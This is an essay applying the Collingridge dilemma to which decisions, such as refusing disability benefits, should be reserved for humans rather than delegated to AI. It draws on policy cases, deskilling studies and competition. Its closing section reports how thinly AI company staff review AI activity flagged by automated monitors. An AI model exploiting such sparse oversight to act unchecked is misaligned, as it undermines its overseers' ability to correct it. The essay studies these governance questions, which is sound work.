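# The Collingridge Dilemma and When to Fix Limits on AI Authority

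## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and how does it apply to decisions kept for humans?

The Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control, is a problem of timing in regulating technology. While a technology is new, a society can change it cheaply but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The book has since become a standard reference, but Genus and Stirling found in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

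A society faces the same problem when it chooses which decisions artificial intelligence (AI) may not make. If it sets limits now, it has to guess what AI will become, but if it waits ten years, offices may already have let go the people who used to do the work.

### Lack of knowledge and lack of power

Collingridge held that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that the dilemma arises because people lack this knowledge early on and lack the power to change the technology later. In Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

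Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a non-renewable fuel. Those effects are now measurable but hard to change.

People in 1908 did worry about cars. In a House of Lords debate that July, recorded in Hansard (1908), the main complaint was dust. Lord Willoughby described cars smothering roadside villages in it, and cited a market gardener who had told a Royal Commission that it destroyed the value of his produce. Willoughby had also counted 932 accidents and 215 deaths in the newspapers of 1907, and regretted the effect on horse-breeding. The country then had about 60,000 cars. These were reasonable concerns, especially the deaths. But better road surfaces largely dealt with the dust, and Lord Montagu of Beaulieu already reported good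 results from dustless paving in Hampshire. Nobody could have worried about lead in petrol, because refiners only began adding it in the 1920s.

The debate also doesn't fit Collingridge's account perfectly, because cars were not that easy to control even then. Willoughby thought that motorists had "every possible social and financial influence behind them", and said that the police could not enforce the limit of twenty miles an hour on open roads. Montagu warned that drastic legislation would hurt many workers and a large amount of capital. So the power to control cars had begun to weaken well before people understood their effects. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. This matters for AI, since the same office may be at an early stage with one decision and a late stage with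 another.

Collingridge argued that technologies are hard to control late because they come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. He called this entrenchment. Roads, suburbs, filling stations and jobs, for example, grew up around the car. *Locked into the car* (2018), a paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), asks whether individuals and governments were ever able to decide the course of the car's adoption, or whether events overtook them.

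### From a device to the power to decide

Controlling the car meant changing the machine or the way people drove it, but controlling AI often means limiting the power people give it. The same program can summarise a medical file for a clerk or refuse the claim on its own, depending only on the power the office has given it.

Most writing on the dilemma and AI focuses on the technology rather than on how much authority to give it. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), for instance, in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the European Union's AI Act as a way to regulate AI systems early while leaving room to adapt. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, offers a better model for authority by comparing AI with government agencies. Legislatures have long delegated power to bodies that know more than they do and whose aims may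 drift from the original ones. Administrative law has detailed rules on when legislatures may delegate, what powers they may hand over, and how to control the agency afterwards.

Delegation means giving an AI system the power to make a decision that takes effect, rather than only advise on it. A reserved decision is one that a rule requires a human or group of humans to make, regardless of what AI can do. The reserved list is the set of decisions reserved under a given law or treaty, or within a given organisation.

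One decision that might be kept for humans is the final refusal of a disability benefit. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays such benefits to former members of the armed forces, already uses a good deal of software to process claims. According to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*, it searches veterans' evidence folders with one tool and uses AI to fill in memos about toxic exposure. But GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that the benefits official Margarita Devlin told lawmakers the automation "will not deny a claim". By the officials' account, then, the VA in effect reserves refusals for humans, though an assurance to a committee is considerably weaker than a statute.

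*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the basic reason for drawing the line between advising and deciding. Permission to act directly can change how fast and how widely consequences spread and whether anyone can reverse them, and it removes a chance to review the decision beforehand. An examiner can ring the claimant's doctor before acting on an AI's recommendation to refuse a claim, but if the AI has the power to refuse, the letter goes out before the examiner can check.

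In practice, a rule that reserves only the decision for a human may cover just a few minutes of the work. Paul Shute, a former VA director of benefits automation, told The War Horse that about 86% of the time a claim was pending was spent gathering the evidence, making sense of it and getting a decision to the veteran. Making the decision is one of the quickest parts. If the examiner reads a software-generated summary instead of the file, what the examiner knows about the claim depends on what the software included.

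Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is control in practice and goes to whoever holds the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep formal authority. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that human control means little once the human's role has shrunk to quickly endorsing what the machine produced.

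Canada handles this sensibly by regulating the advice as well. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision counts as partly automated even when an officer makes it, if a system recommended approving or denying the benefit. Safeguards such as an impact assessment then apply to the recommendation too. A reserved list addresses the separate question of who may make the refusal take effect.

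### What nobody can know early

Reliability is the obvious unknown, and it is hard to establish even for tools in daily use. GovExec's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that VA officials told a congressional hearing in 2026 that wider use of AI had not coincided with more errors, and that Democrats disputed this. If people cannot agree on how well present tools assist, a forecast of how well a later system would decide deserves little trust, whether it is favorable or unfavorable. Shute also said that no technology today can replicate the intricacies of a disability decision. He may be right, but his claim covers only current technology, so a limit based on it would need checking every time AI improves.

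The system's effects on the people and institutions around it are harder to foresee. An examiner who spends five years approving summaries may lose the skill of reading a raw file. Claimants may learn to write for the software. Managers may decide they need fewer or less experienced examiners. Testing the AI on old claims would not reveal these effects, because they develop as people use it.

The last unknown is which decisions people will want kept for humans, since the values they use to judge this can change. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) study how technological developments change values, not only how well people live up to them. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, by Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, uses the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death as historical cases. Each left people unsure what was right in situations that had not existed before. Something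 similar could happen with decisions about benefits. Claimants who now insist that only a person should be able to refuse their claim might come to prefer a machine whose decisions don't vary with mood or fatigue. Or they might value a human hearing more once it has become rare. A survey taken now could not settle which of these will happen.

An office can estimate some of these unknowns, such as an error rate. When the unknowns are changes in institutions and values, the office is closer to making what Collingridge called a decision under ignorance, where the person choosing cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone put probabilities on them. His remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

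### Two kinds of entrenchment, two opposite errors

Collingridge's word "entrenchment" needs splitting in two once the subject is authority.

Entrenchment in practice is the state in which people, skills, budgets and other systems depend on AI making a decision, so that it is hard to return the decision to humans. Losing staff could bring this about at a benefits office. According to FedScoop, Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of Congress, said that the VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, and that this made it harder to keep a human in the loop. The figure does not show that AI caused the cuts, and humans at the VA still sign decisions. But an office that had delegated refusals to AI and then lost its examiners would have to recruit and train new ones before it could take that power back, and claims would pile up in the meantime.

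Entrenching a rule in law means making it harder to change than ordinary law. A legislature might put the rule in a constitution that only a large majority can amend, or a government might sign a treaty that it cannot alter alone. The British motor-car law of 1908, by contrast, was temporary. The government was renewing it again through a bill to continue expiring laws, because other business had left no time for a replacement. The government's spokesman hoped that the delay would help people to agree, so that the next law could be permanent. The episode suggests caution in judging from a rule's legal form how readily it will change, since this law stayed in force although Parliament could easily have changed it and the government admitted that it needed amending in many particulars.

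Each kind of entrenchment can lock in a different mistake. The first is delegating a decision that should have stayed with humans. Software refuses claimants the office should have paid, or it applies the rules correctly but leaves claimants with nobody who can listen to what the form left out. Entrenchment in practice then makes the delegation hard to withdraw.

The opposite mistake is to reserve for humans a decision that AI would have made better. Rushed examiners then keep missing the one page in a thick file that proves the claim, and people wait months for money that an AI would have granted in a day. A reservation written into a constitution or treaty may outlast the reason for it by decades. *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns about quick endorsement but acknowledges that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot get or afford a professional. It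 asks what AI delegation is better or worse than, and for whom, which is the right question to ask about both mistakes.

Reserving too few decisions for humans is a more visible mistake than reserving too many. When a machine refuses a claim, the claimant can complain about the machine, and a journalist can write the story. But a claimant refused by a tired examiner cannot know that an AI would have paid. Counting scandals therefore tends to understate the harm of reserving too many decisions.

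### Four policies

Broadly, a society has four options for any decision it might want to keep for humans, such as refusing someone disability benefits.

The legislature can set a permanent limit now by entrenching in law a rule that only a human may refuse the benefit. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) supports such limits with the idea of a "Non-Delegable Core", meaning the governing decisions whose legitimacy depends on human authority. It names as a predecessor the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. If the limit is based on legitimacy, a lower error rate is no reason to lift it. The risk is that people will reserve the wrong decisions, because they have to choose before they know what they will come to want.

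A provisional limit set now has the same immediate effect as a permanent one, but it comes up for review, or lapses, on a set date. Canada has a rule of this kind for its federal departments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is due for review every two years. The text in force in April 2024 sorts decisions into four levels of impact. At the lower two, where effects are likely to be reversible, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision. Whether a disability refusal falls in the upper levels depends on the department's impact assessment, though one that leaves somebody without an income for years surely ought to. France put a limit on automated judgments into law as early as 1978, and the later history of that law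 is relevant to whether such rules keep up with technology.

The third policy is to run a limited trial first, letting AI refuse claims in a few places for a fixed period to see what happens. The United States is trying something close to this in Medicare, its public health insurance for older people. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes the case of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition. Medicare three times refused an injection that was part of his treatment, and he learned only at the third refusal that AI had made the decision. A trial is meant to show how often the system is wrong, which one patient's story cannot do, but only people who see the results can learn this from it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns for stricter limits, sued the government in March 2026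 for information about the programme. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) argues from the records EFF has obtained that government use of automated decisions needs stronger legal limits.

Finally, a society can let offices delegate to AI as they see fit and set a limit only after harm appears. American health insurance has partly taken this approach. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes federal and state protections at a time when AI was spreading through claims review and Congress was still considering legislation. Lawmakers who wait can target a harm they have seen, and they avoid banning uses that would have turned out well. But some claimants are harmed first, and the office may have no examiners left by the time lawmakers set the limit.

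A country can set different policies for different decisions, and even for different outcomes of the same decision. For the next few years, it could let AI grant benefits in clear cases but allow only humans to refuse them, since a wrongly granted benefit costs the office money but does not leave a disabled person without any.

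## What did Collingridge recommend, and does his advice hold up?

Collingridge responded to his dilemma by giving up on predicting technology's effects and looking for ways to make mistakes easy to correct, rather than concluding that people cannot control technology. On this view, a government that cannot tell whether AI should be allowed to refuse disability claims should choose the arrangement it can most easily change once it finds out.

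The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists never prove a theory true and make progress by finding where their theories fail. Croy explains that Collingridge applied this to decisions and denied that anyone can ever justify one. This set him against Bayesian decision theory, in which a person lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a value, and picks the option with the best average value. Collingridge thought this could not work for a new technology, because people have to decide under ignorance. Genus and Stirling add that when people accept only fully justified decisions as rational, they put strong pressure on one another to play down what they do not know.

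### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge gave his advice in three forms that he regarded as equivalent: make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. A benefits office makes a correctable decision if it can take back the AI's power to refuse claims. Its system is controllable if the office can adjust the AI while it is running, for instance by restricting it to simpler cases, and see the effect within weeks. The office keeps its options open by employing examiners who can still decide a claim from the raw file. The three are less interchangeable than Collingridge suggested, since an office might be able to adjust its AI every day and still have nobody left who could take over the AI's work.

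How easily people can correct a wrong decision depends partly on how soon they notice the error. Collingridge therefore emphasized monitoring, which he defined as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". If an AI wrongly refuses a claim, the office may find out when the claimant appeals, but a claimant who is ill may never appeal. To find out whether an AI would have decided better than the office's examiners, the office would have to run it on the same files without acting on its decisions, then compare the results.

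An error does harm until someone corrects it, and Collingridge preferred choices where being wrong would "make little difference to the final pay-off". An office can sometimes reduce that harm without settling whether an examiner or an AI should decide claims. If it pays claimants a basic amount while they appeal, a wrongful refusal by either does less damage.

Control cost is the cost of applying the remedy. To undo a delegation, the office may have to recruit examiners and reopen old files. To undo a reservation, lawmakers have to change a rule, which is fairly easy for a departmental directive and very hard for a constitution.

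When nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge advised choosing the option with the lowest fixed cost, so that less money is lost if the choice turns out badly. A reserved list has a low fixed cost while the examiners are still in their jobs. A national claims system designed to run without examiners has a high fixed cost, but an AI service that the office rents by the month may not.

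Collingridge admitted that all this is usually expensive. In a passage that Croy quotes, he wrote that people pay for controllability with "high control costs". This is confusing if control cost means the cost of the remedy. The sensible reading is that an office pays beforehand for monitoring and spare staff so that the remedy is cheap later.

### A ban, a provisional limit or a trial?

Which of these is easiest to correct depends on the mistake. The table compares them for the refusal of disability benefits.

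| Policy | If AI would decide worse than examiners | If AI would decide better than examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | The AI refuses nobody, so there is nothing to correct | The office may never notice, and lawmakers may need a constitutional amendment to change course |
| Provisional limit | Claimants have the same protection while the limit lasts | Lawmakers can lift the limit at the review, if someone has gathered the evidence |
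| Limited trial | Some claimants wrongly lose money, but the office can stop and still has its other examiners | The office learns soonest, while claimants outside the trial wait |

Collingridge's criterion cannot settle the choice among the three options until people say which mistake they fear more. Those who worry about delegating too much authority to AI will consider a ban the safest option, because it prevents the error that would be hard to correct. Only those who worry about reserving too much authority for humans will see the ban itself as hard to correct.

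"Reversible" also has two meanings here. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, counts a technology as reversible if people can both stop its further deployment and undo its bad outcomes. An office might easily meet the first condition by switching off the AI. It could then pay the people it had wrongly refused what they were owed, but it could not restore a home that one of them had lost in the meantime. The same distinction applies to reservations. Parliament can lift a limit to speed up future claims, but earlier claimants will still have spent a year waiting.

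A small trial limits the harm from errors, but it also makes them harder to detect. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims a year, its examiners are wrong in 10% of these refusals, and an AI would be wrong in 12%. The office would wrongly refuse 200 more people a year if the AI made every refusal, but only 20 more if the AI made a tenth of them. However, 20 extra errors in 1,000 cases is only about twice the usual random variation, so managers could still argue after a year that it was bad luck, which they could not do with 200 extra errors in 10,000 cases. Either way, someone would have to recheck every refusal to get these numbers.

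For refusals, the best starting point by Collingridge's measures is probably a provisional limit, with the AI running silently alongside the examiners. The office can then detect either mistake without letting the AI harm anyone. But the office still wouldn't learn how claimants and staff behave once the AI's decisions take effect, so it might then have to run a trial. The value of waiting for such evidence depends on what claimants lose in the meantime, and economists have modelled this trade-off formally.

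### The hedging circle and other obstacles

Entrenchment makes mistakes hard to correct, and so does what Collingridge called a "hedging circle", in which people guard against a future need and thereby help to create it. His example was electricity supply.

Genus and Stirling describe how the circle works. Planners have to forecast electricity demand years ahead, and they forecast high because they think of error mainly as failing to meet expected demand. The supply system offers little variety and relies on large central power stations, so they build more of these. Consumers adjust to the extra supply by using more electricity. Demand therefore grows as forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right to build. Smaller local generators and energy efficiency look riskier throughout, because the planners judge them against a forecast that building large stations helps to fulfil.

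Because of this circle, rising demand is poor evidence that the planners chose well. It does not prove that the power stations were a mistake, since consumers may have been glad of the extra electricity.

Something similar could happen in a benefits office. Managers expect more claims, so they buy an AI to decide them, and they stop replacing examiners who retire. Faster decisions encourage more people to apply. The office soon receives more claims than its remaining examiners could handle, and the managers point to the volume as proof that they needed the AI.

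The same kind of circle can keep a limit on AI in place. Lawmakers who fear a scandal allow only humans to refuse claims, so no office develops good ways to audit AI refusals or hear appeals against them. When the limit comes up for review, officials truthfully report that offices are not ready to delegate refusals, and lawmakers renew the limit. To break either circle, an office has to keep the alternative usable, by retaining experienced examiners in the first case and testing its audits of AI refusals in the second.

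Collingridge named competition as another obstacle. Firms or countries that race to improve one technology tend to stop looking for alternatives to it. For example, suppliers of claims software might compete over how many claims their AI can decide alone and neglect tools that help an examiner find the page that proves a claim.

Dogmatic experts are another obstacle. Collingridge thought that experts tend to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations that commission their work. Genus and Stirling describe what he called the Kehoe problem, in which a few experts dominate a field. Kehoe was the most respected researcher on lead pollution in the 1930s, and his work led to a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. The case complicates the story of the car, because lead stayed in petrol partly through a lack of independent criticism as well as a lack of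 time. A benefits office runs the same risk if its only figures on the AI's errors come from the company that sold the system.

The last obstacle is scale. Collingridge looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such projects may be cheap to run once they work, but they are slow and expensive to correct.

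AI does well on some of these indicators, since an office can install it in months and switch it off in minutes. But if one system decides every claim in a country, it is a very large unit, and it can repeat a single error in thousands of files before anyone notices. An international treaty on reserved decisions would also be a large unit. It would take years to negotiate, and any mistake in it would bind every signatory.

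### What is correctability worth?

Croy agreed that it matters whether people can correct a technology, but he thought Collingridge had undermined his own case. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and no developer can spend the whole budget on finding and fixing errors. To decide how much to spend, the developer needs some idea of what monitoring will cost and how bad the errors will be. But Collingridge had said nobody can know such things early. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody had the means to do it or the foresight to try.

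This objection is weaker for a benefits office than for the car. The office knows what an examiner earns, so it can work out the cost of paying fifty of them to keep up their skills, though it can't easily estimate how likely it is to need them.

Croy also argued that even if mistakes are inevitable, they may be rare or trivial, in which case an expensive safeguard is a waste. Collingridge tried to avoid this problem by claiming that people can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy replied that people build technologies to achieve goals, so whether flexibility is worth the expense depends on those surroundings. He seems right. An AI that rejects bus pass applications and one that rejects disability claims might be equally easy to switch off, but it would be strange to spend as much on monitoring the first as the second.

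He also pointed out that speed sometimes matters more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. The same applies to a long backlog of claims: if people are going without money while they wait, a slow and carefully monitored rollout harms them.

Croy was equally doubtful about keeping options open. Every choice closes some options and opens others. An office that reserves refusals for humans, for example, loses the chance to learn from real AI refusals but keeps its examiners in practice. The number of options that remain is always practically infinite, so trying to maximise it makes no sense. People want more *desirable* options, and they cannot tell which these are without some prediction.

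Collingridge goes too far when he argues that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer a correctable path, and that people might as well choose at random. Two options seldom cost the same, but when they do and seem equally promising, the one that is easier to undo is surely the better bet, even for someone who has no idea what might go wrong.

Croy resolved the dilemma by rejecting the choice between knowing nothing early and knowing everything too late. People can often partly predict a technology's effects. In 1990, for instance, they could forecast the consequences of electric cars much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars. The effects of letting AI refuse benefit claims are also partly predictable. Benefits offices have long experience of wrongful refusals, appeals and backlogs, even though they have little experience of machines that refuse claims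 on their own.

He therefore made the more modest recommendation that developers pursue a mix of paths and make sure at least some are easy to correct, rather than require this of every technology. The less they know, the more varied the mix should be, and they can narrow it as their predictions start to succeed. For example, a country could have examiners in one region make all refusals without AI advice, examiners in another make them with it, and an AI in a third refuse claims that plainly fail a basic condition such as residence. The country would learn more than it would from a single national policy, and it could fall back on whichever arrangement worked. But two people with the same illness would face different procedures because of where they live, which many would reasonably resent.

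Croy applied this to computers in education, where some systems made teaching decisions themselves and others advised the teacher. He judged the advisory systems easier to correct, because teachers can adapt to new situations and sometimes learn from a single case. He added that this would hold unless computers came to rival human judgment and learning. That was a distant possibility in 1996, but an office now has to check whether it has happened for each kind of decision. However good the computer is, another reason to prefer advisory systems is that an office that uses AI only for advice still employs people who can make the decisions, provided they do more than sign its recommendations.

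### Who gets to correct the mistake?

Stirling later went further than Collingridge and argued, with Ian Scoones, that trying to control the modern world is futile. One contributor to *Control in Crisis*, a 2020 forum in Issues in Science and Technology, replied that control comes in degrees and asked who exerts it.

According to Genus and Stirling, writers who cite the dilemma neglect this question of power, though it mattered a great deal to Collingridge. He drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured small policy changes that the affected groups keep adjusting among themselves. Collingridge thought that learning by trial and error requires groups with different interests to share power, "each having a veto". He expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a particular policy.

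A review date is therefore not enough for a reserved list. If only the office and its software supplier can see the error records, they can choose which evidence the reviewers see. Claimants' groups would need access to those records and some power to act on them.

However, giving every group a veto seems like a bad idea. Examiners could use theirs to protect their jobs long after an AI had become better at the work, and suppliers could use theirs to block any limit. Genus and Stirling also fault Collingridge for not explaining how to identify the affected people or give them real influence. This is difficult with disability benefits because many future claimants are healthy today and have no reason to take part.

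Other critics have called Collingridge an "externalist", meaning that he treated technology as something separate that society steers from outside. He answered in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling call the reply somewhat defensive, but note that he did study how large firms and policymakers together promote inflexible technologies.

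The criticism partly applies to limits on AI. If a law allows only humans to issue refusals, suppliers will build systems that write recommendations, and offices will train examiners to review them. The limit then changes both the technology and the examiner's job, which it was meant to protect. An office that monitors only the AI's error rate would miss these changes.

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt defend Collingridge's advice but question the dilemma itself. They doubt that its assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act still fit the way people do research. Much research now has a practical purpose from the start, so people can debate the purpose before they know the consequences. Lawmakers could do the same with AI by asking whether an office wants it in order to pay people sooner or to employ fewer examiners. If the office answered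 honestly, they could debate that purpose without a forecast.

Liebert and Schmidt also warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies altogether. Collingridge came close to this in a 1983 book, where he argued for ending research on the breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes, because the technology was so inflexible. It seems wiser to treat ease of correction as one consideration among several.

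### When knowledge and control come apart

Collingridge suggested that people gain knowledge of a technology as they lose control of it. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, examines knowledge and control separately. Conditions of knowledge determine whether people understand a risk well enough to choose a response, and conditions of control determine whether they have the legal power, political support and administrative capacity to carry it out.

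Knowledge of a technology's harms and the ability to control it do not always move in opposite directions. A new engine may emit pollutants that chemists already understand, so people can know a good deal about its harms early. When biologists began to combine DNA from different organisms in the 1970s, they knew little about the danger, but control was strong. The researchers were a small community that depended on public funding, and they paused the work while experts assessed it.

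Parson lists nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, among the well-managed risks. Operators could not fully calculate the chance of an accident, but there were few plants, run by competent organisations that could add several layers of protection. Parson cites an estimate that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 caused about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. This is good evidence that people can make an inflexible technology fairly safe. But Collingridge also worried about building expensive power stations that nobody turns out to need, which a good safety record does not prevent, and Parson acknowledges that disposing of nuclear waste remains a serious problem.

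Parson counts AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers so many activities that lawmakers easily regulate too much or too little. A reserved list partly avoids this problem because it names a decision instead of a technology. The final refusal of a disability benefit is a legal act that a known agency performs and records, whatever software it uses. While the agency still has its examiners, control over that decision is strong, even though little is known about how staff and claimants will adapt to AI. This is a better position than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest, and a reason to act before the examiners leave.

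When waiting for better knowledge would risk serious harm, Parson favours early controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. He would give technically competent bodies more authority to make these changes, though he admits this would move some power away from democratic institutions. Collingridge's distrust of experts is a reason to be cautious about giving them this authority. Every software supplier will most want to persuade the official who can shorten the reserved list on technical evidence.

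## How does authority given to AI become hard to take back?

A benefits office can withdraw its AI's power to refuse claims with a one-line instruction, but somebody else then has to decide those claims. By that time the examiners may have lost their skill or left, and other systems may rely on the AI's speed. Whoever stops first may lose ground to competitors, people who gain from the arrangement may defend it, and officials may no longer feel that the decisions are theirs. These obstacles are more specific than the ones Collingridge listed, and the evidence for them is uneven.

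### Skill and staff

Professionals who use AI every day may practise less or pay less attention, and so perform worse when the AI is off. An office that withdrew its AI would then get worse decisions than it did before adopting it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used the AI only on certain dates, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

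Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though the true effect could be small. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been rushing, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

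In the months after the AI arrived, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it. The rate with AI was no better than the 28.4% from before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated AI's benefits because using AI had lowered the unaided detection rates they compared it with. A manager who sees only current figures would conclude that the AI was worth keeping, even if it had caused the decline that made it look useful.

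A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The confidence interval rules out a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. The two teams also measured different things.

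The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of the gap between the first and last figures. The AI helped these doctors while it was on, but the trial detected no lasting gain or loss in their skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the harm may fade once the AI is gone. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), doesn't fit this explanation very well. It followed a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years and found no decline in the rooms without it. But doctors can improve for many reasons in three years, which could hide a loss. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling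 inconsistent, which seems fair.

So a few months of assistance probably doesn't ruin an experienced doctor's skills. None of these studies tested people who had let a machine decide for five years, or trainees who had never worked without one. A doctor using AI also still handles the instrument and looks at the screen, whereas an examiner whose AI refuses claims on its own may never open the file.

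An office can't refresh the skills of people it no longer employs, and it may lose them before it delegates anything to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. If students hear that claims examining has no future and train for something else, the office will need AI because it can't recruit examiners.

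### Speed and volume

As AI speeds up the work around a human decision, the human becomes the main cause of delay. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explains this with Amdahl's law. Under this rule from computing, the part of a process that stays slow limits how much the whole process can speed up.

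Suppose a disability claim takes 100 days, with 90 spent gathering evidence and 10 waiting for an examiner to decide. Removing the examiner would save at most 10% of the time. If AI then gathers the evidence ten times faster, the claim takes 19 days, and removing the examiner could cut that wait by more than half, even though the examiner is no slower than before. In general, if the human stage takes *h* days, the rest takes *m* days and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the human share of the total is *h*/(*h* + *m*/*k*), which approaches 100% as *k* grows.

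Once the office lets AI decide claims, the number of claims may grow to match the AI's capacity, as in Collingridge's hedging circle, and the legislature may require decisions within a fortnight. If the AI decides 10,000 claims a month and an examiner can decide 100, the office needs 100 examiners before it can switch the AI off without creating a backlog.

Connections between systems make late action even harder. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that a fault can spread from one system to others until it is too late to contain, as when a country closes its borders after a disease is widespread. They also expect manual oversight to fail at large scale, and think automated oversight may therefore become necessary. They may be right, but an office that installs a second AI to check the first would have to replace both to take the decision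 back.

### What AI companies have handed over

The companies that develop AI have gone furthest in delegating to it. Pistillo and colleagues use these companies' published figures to track the work of AI research, the review of that work, and the decisions about it.

Much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI has moved from people to AI. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude also "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. These figures measure activity, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that how activity relates to research progress is uncertain.

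People now review very little of what the AI does. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two records per thousand, people see at most about one in a million of all records. At that rate, staff would need nearly two years to read 5,000 flags from a single incident, though they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

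The report is less consistent about decisions. According to its summary, companies increasingly hand off high-level decisions to AI, such as safety assessments and whether to deploy a model. But in the detailed account, people still set the overall direction of research and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The detailed account is more believable, because the summary's claim rests on the share of work that AI leads, and people still approve that work.

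In effect, these companies reserve some decisions for humans, but it is unclear which ones. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not yet named them. The people who make those decisions also depend on code that AI wrote and test results that AI summarised. If an AI workday were worth a human one, which nobody has shown, OpenAI would need almost seven times its research staff to do the same amount of research without AI. It would more likely do less research, which a company in a race would find hard to accept.

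### Competition

When one firm delegates decisions to AI, its costs fall, and its rivals do the same to keep up. The first firm to return those decisions to people would then have higher costs than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen between companies and between states, especially in military and economic planning. AI companies face strong pressure to delegate. Anthropic reports that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and the companies expect that an early lead could last.

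AI can have this effect even when it works with people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working without AI will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. These teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well.

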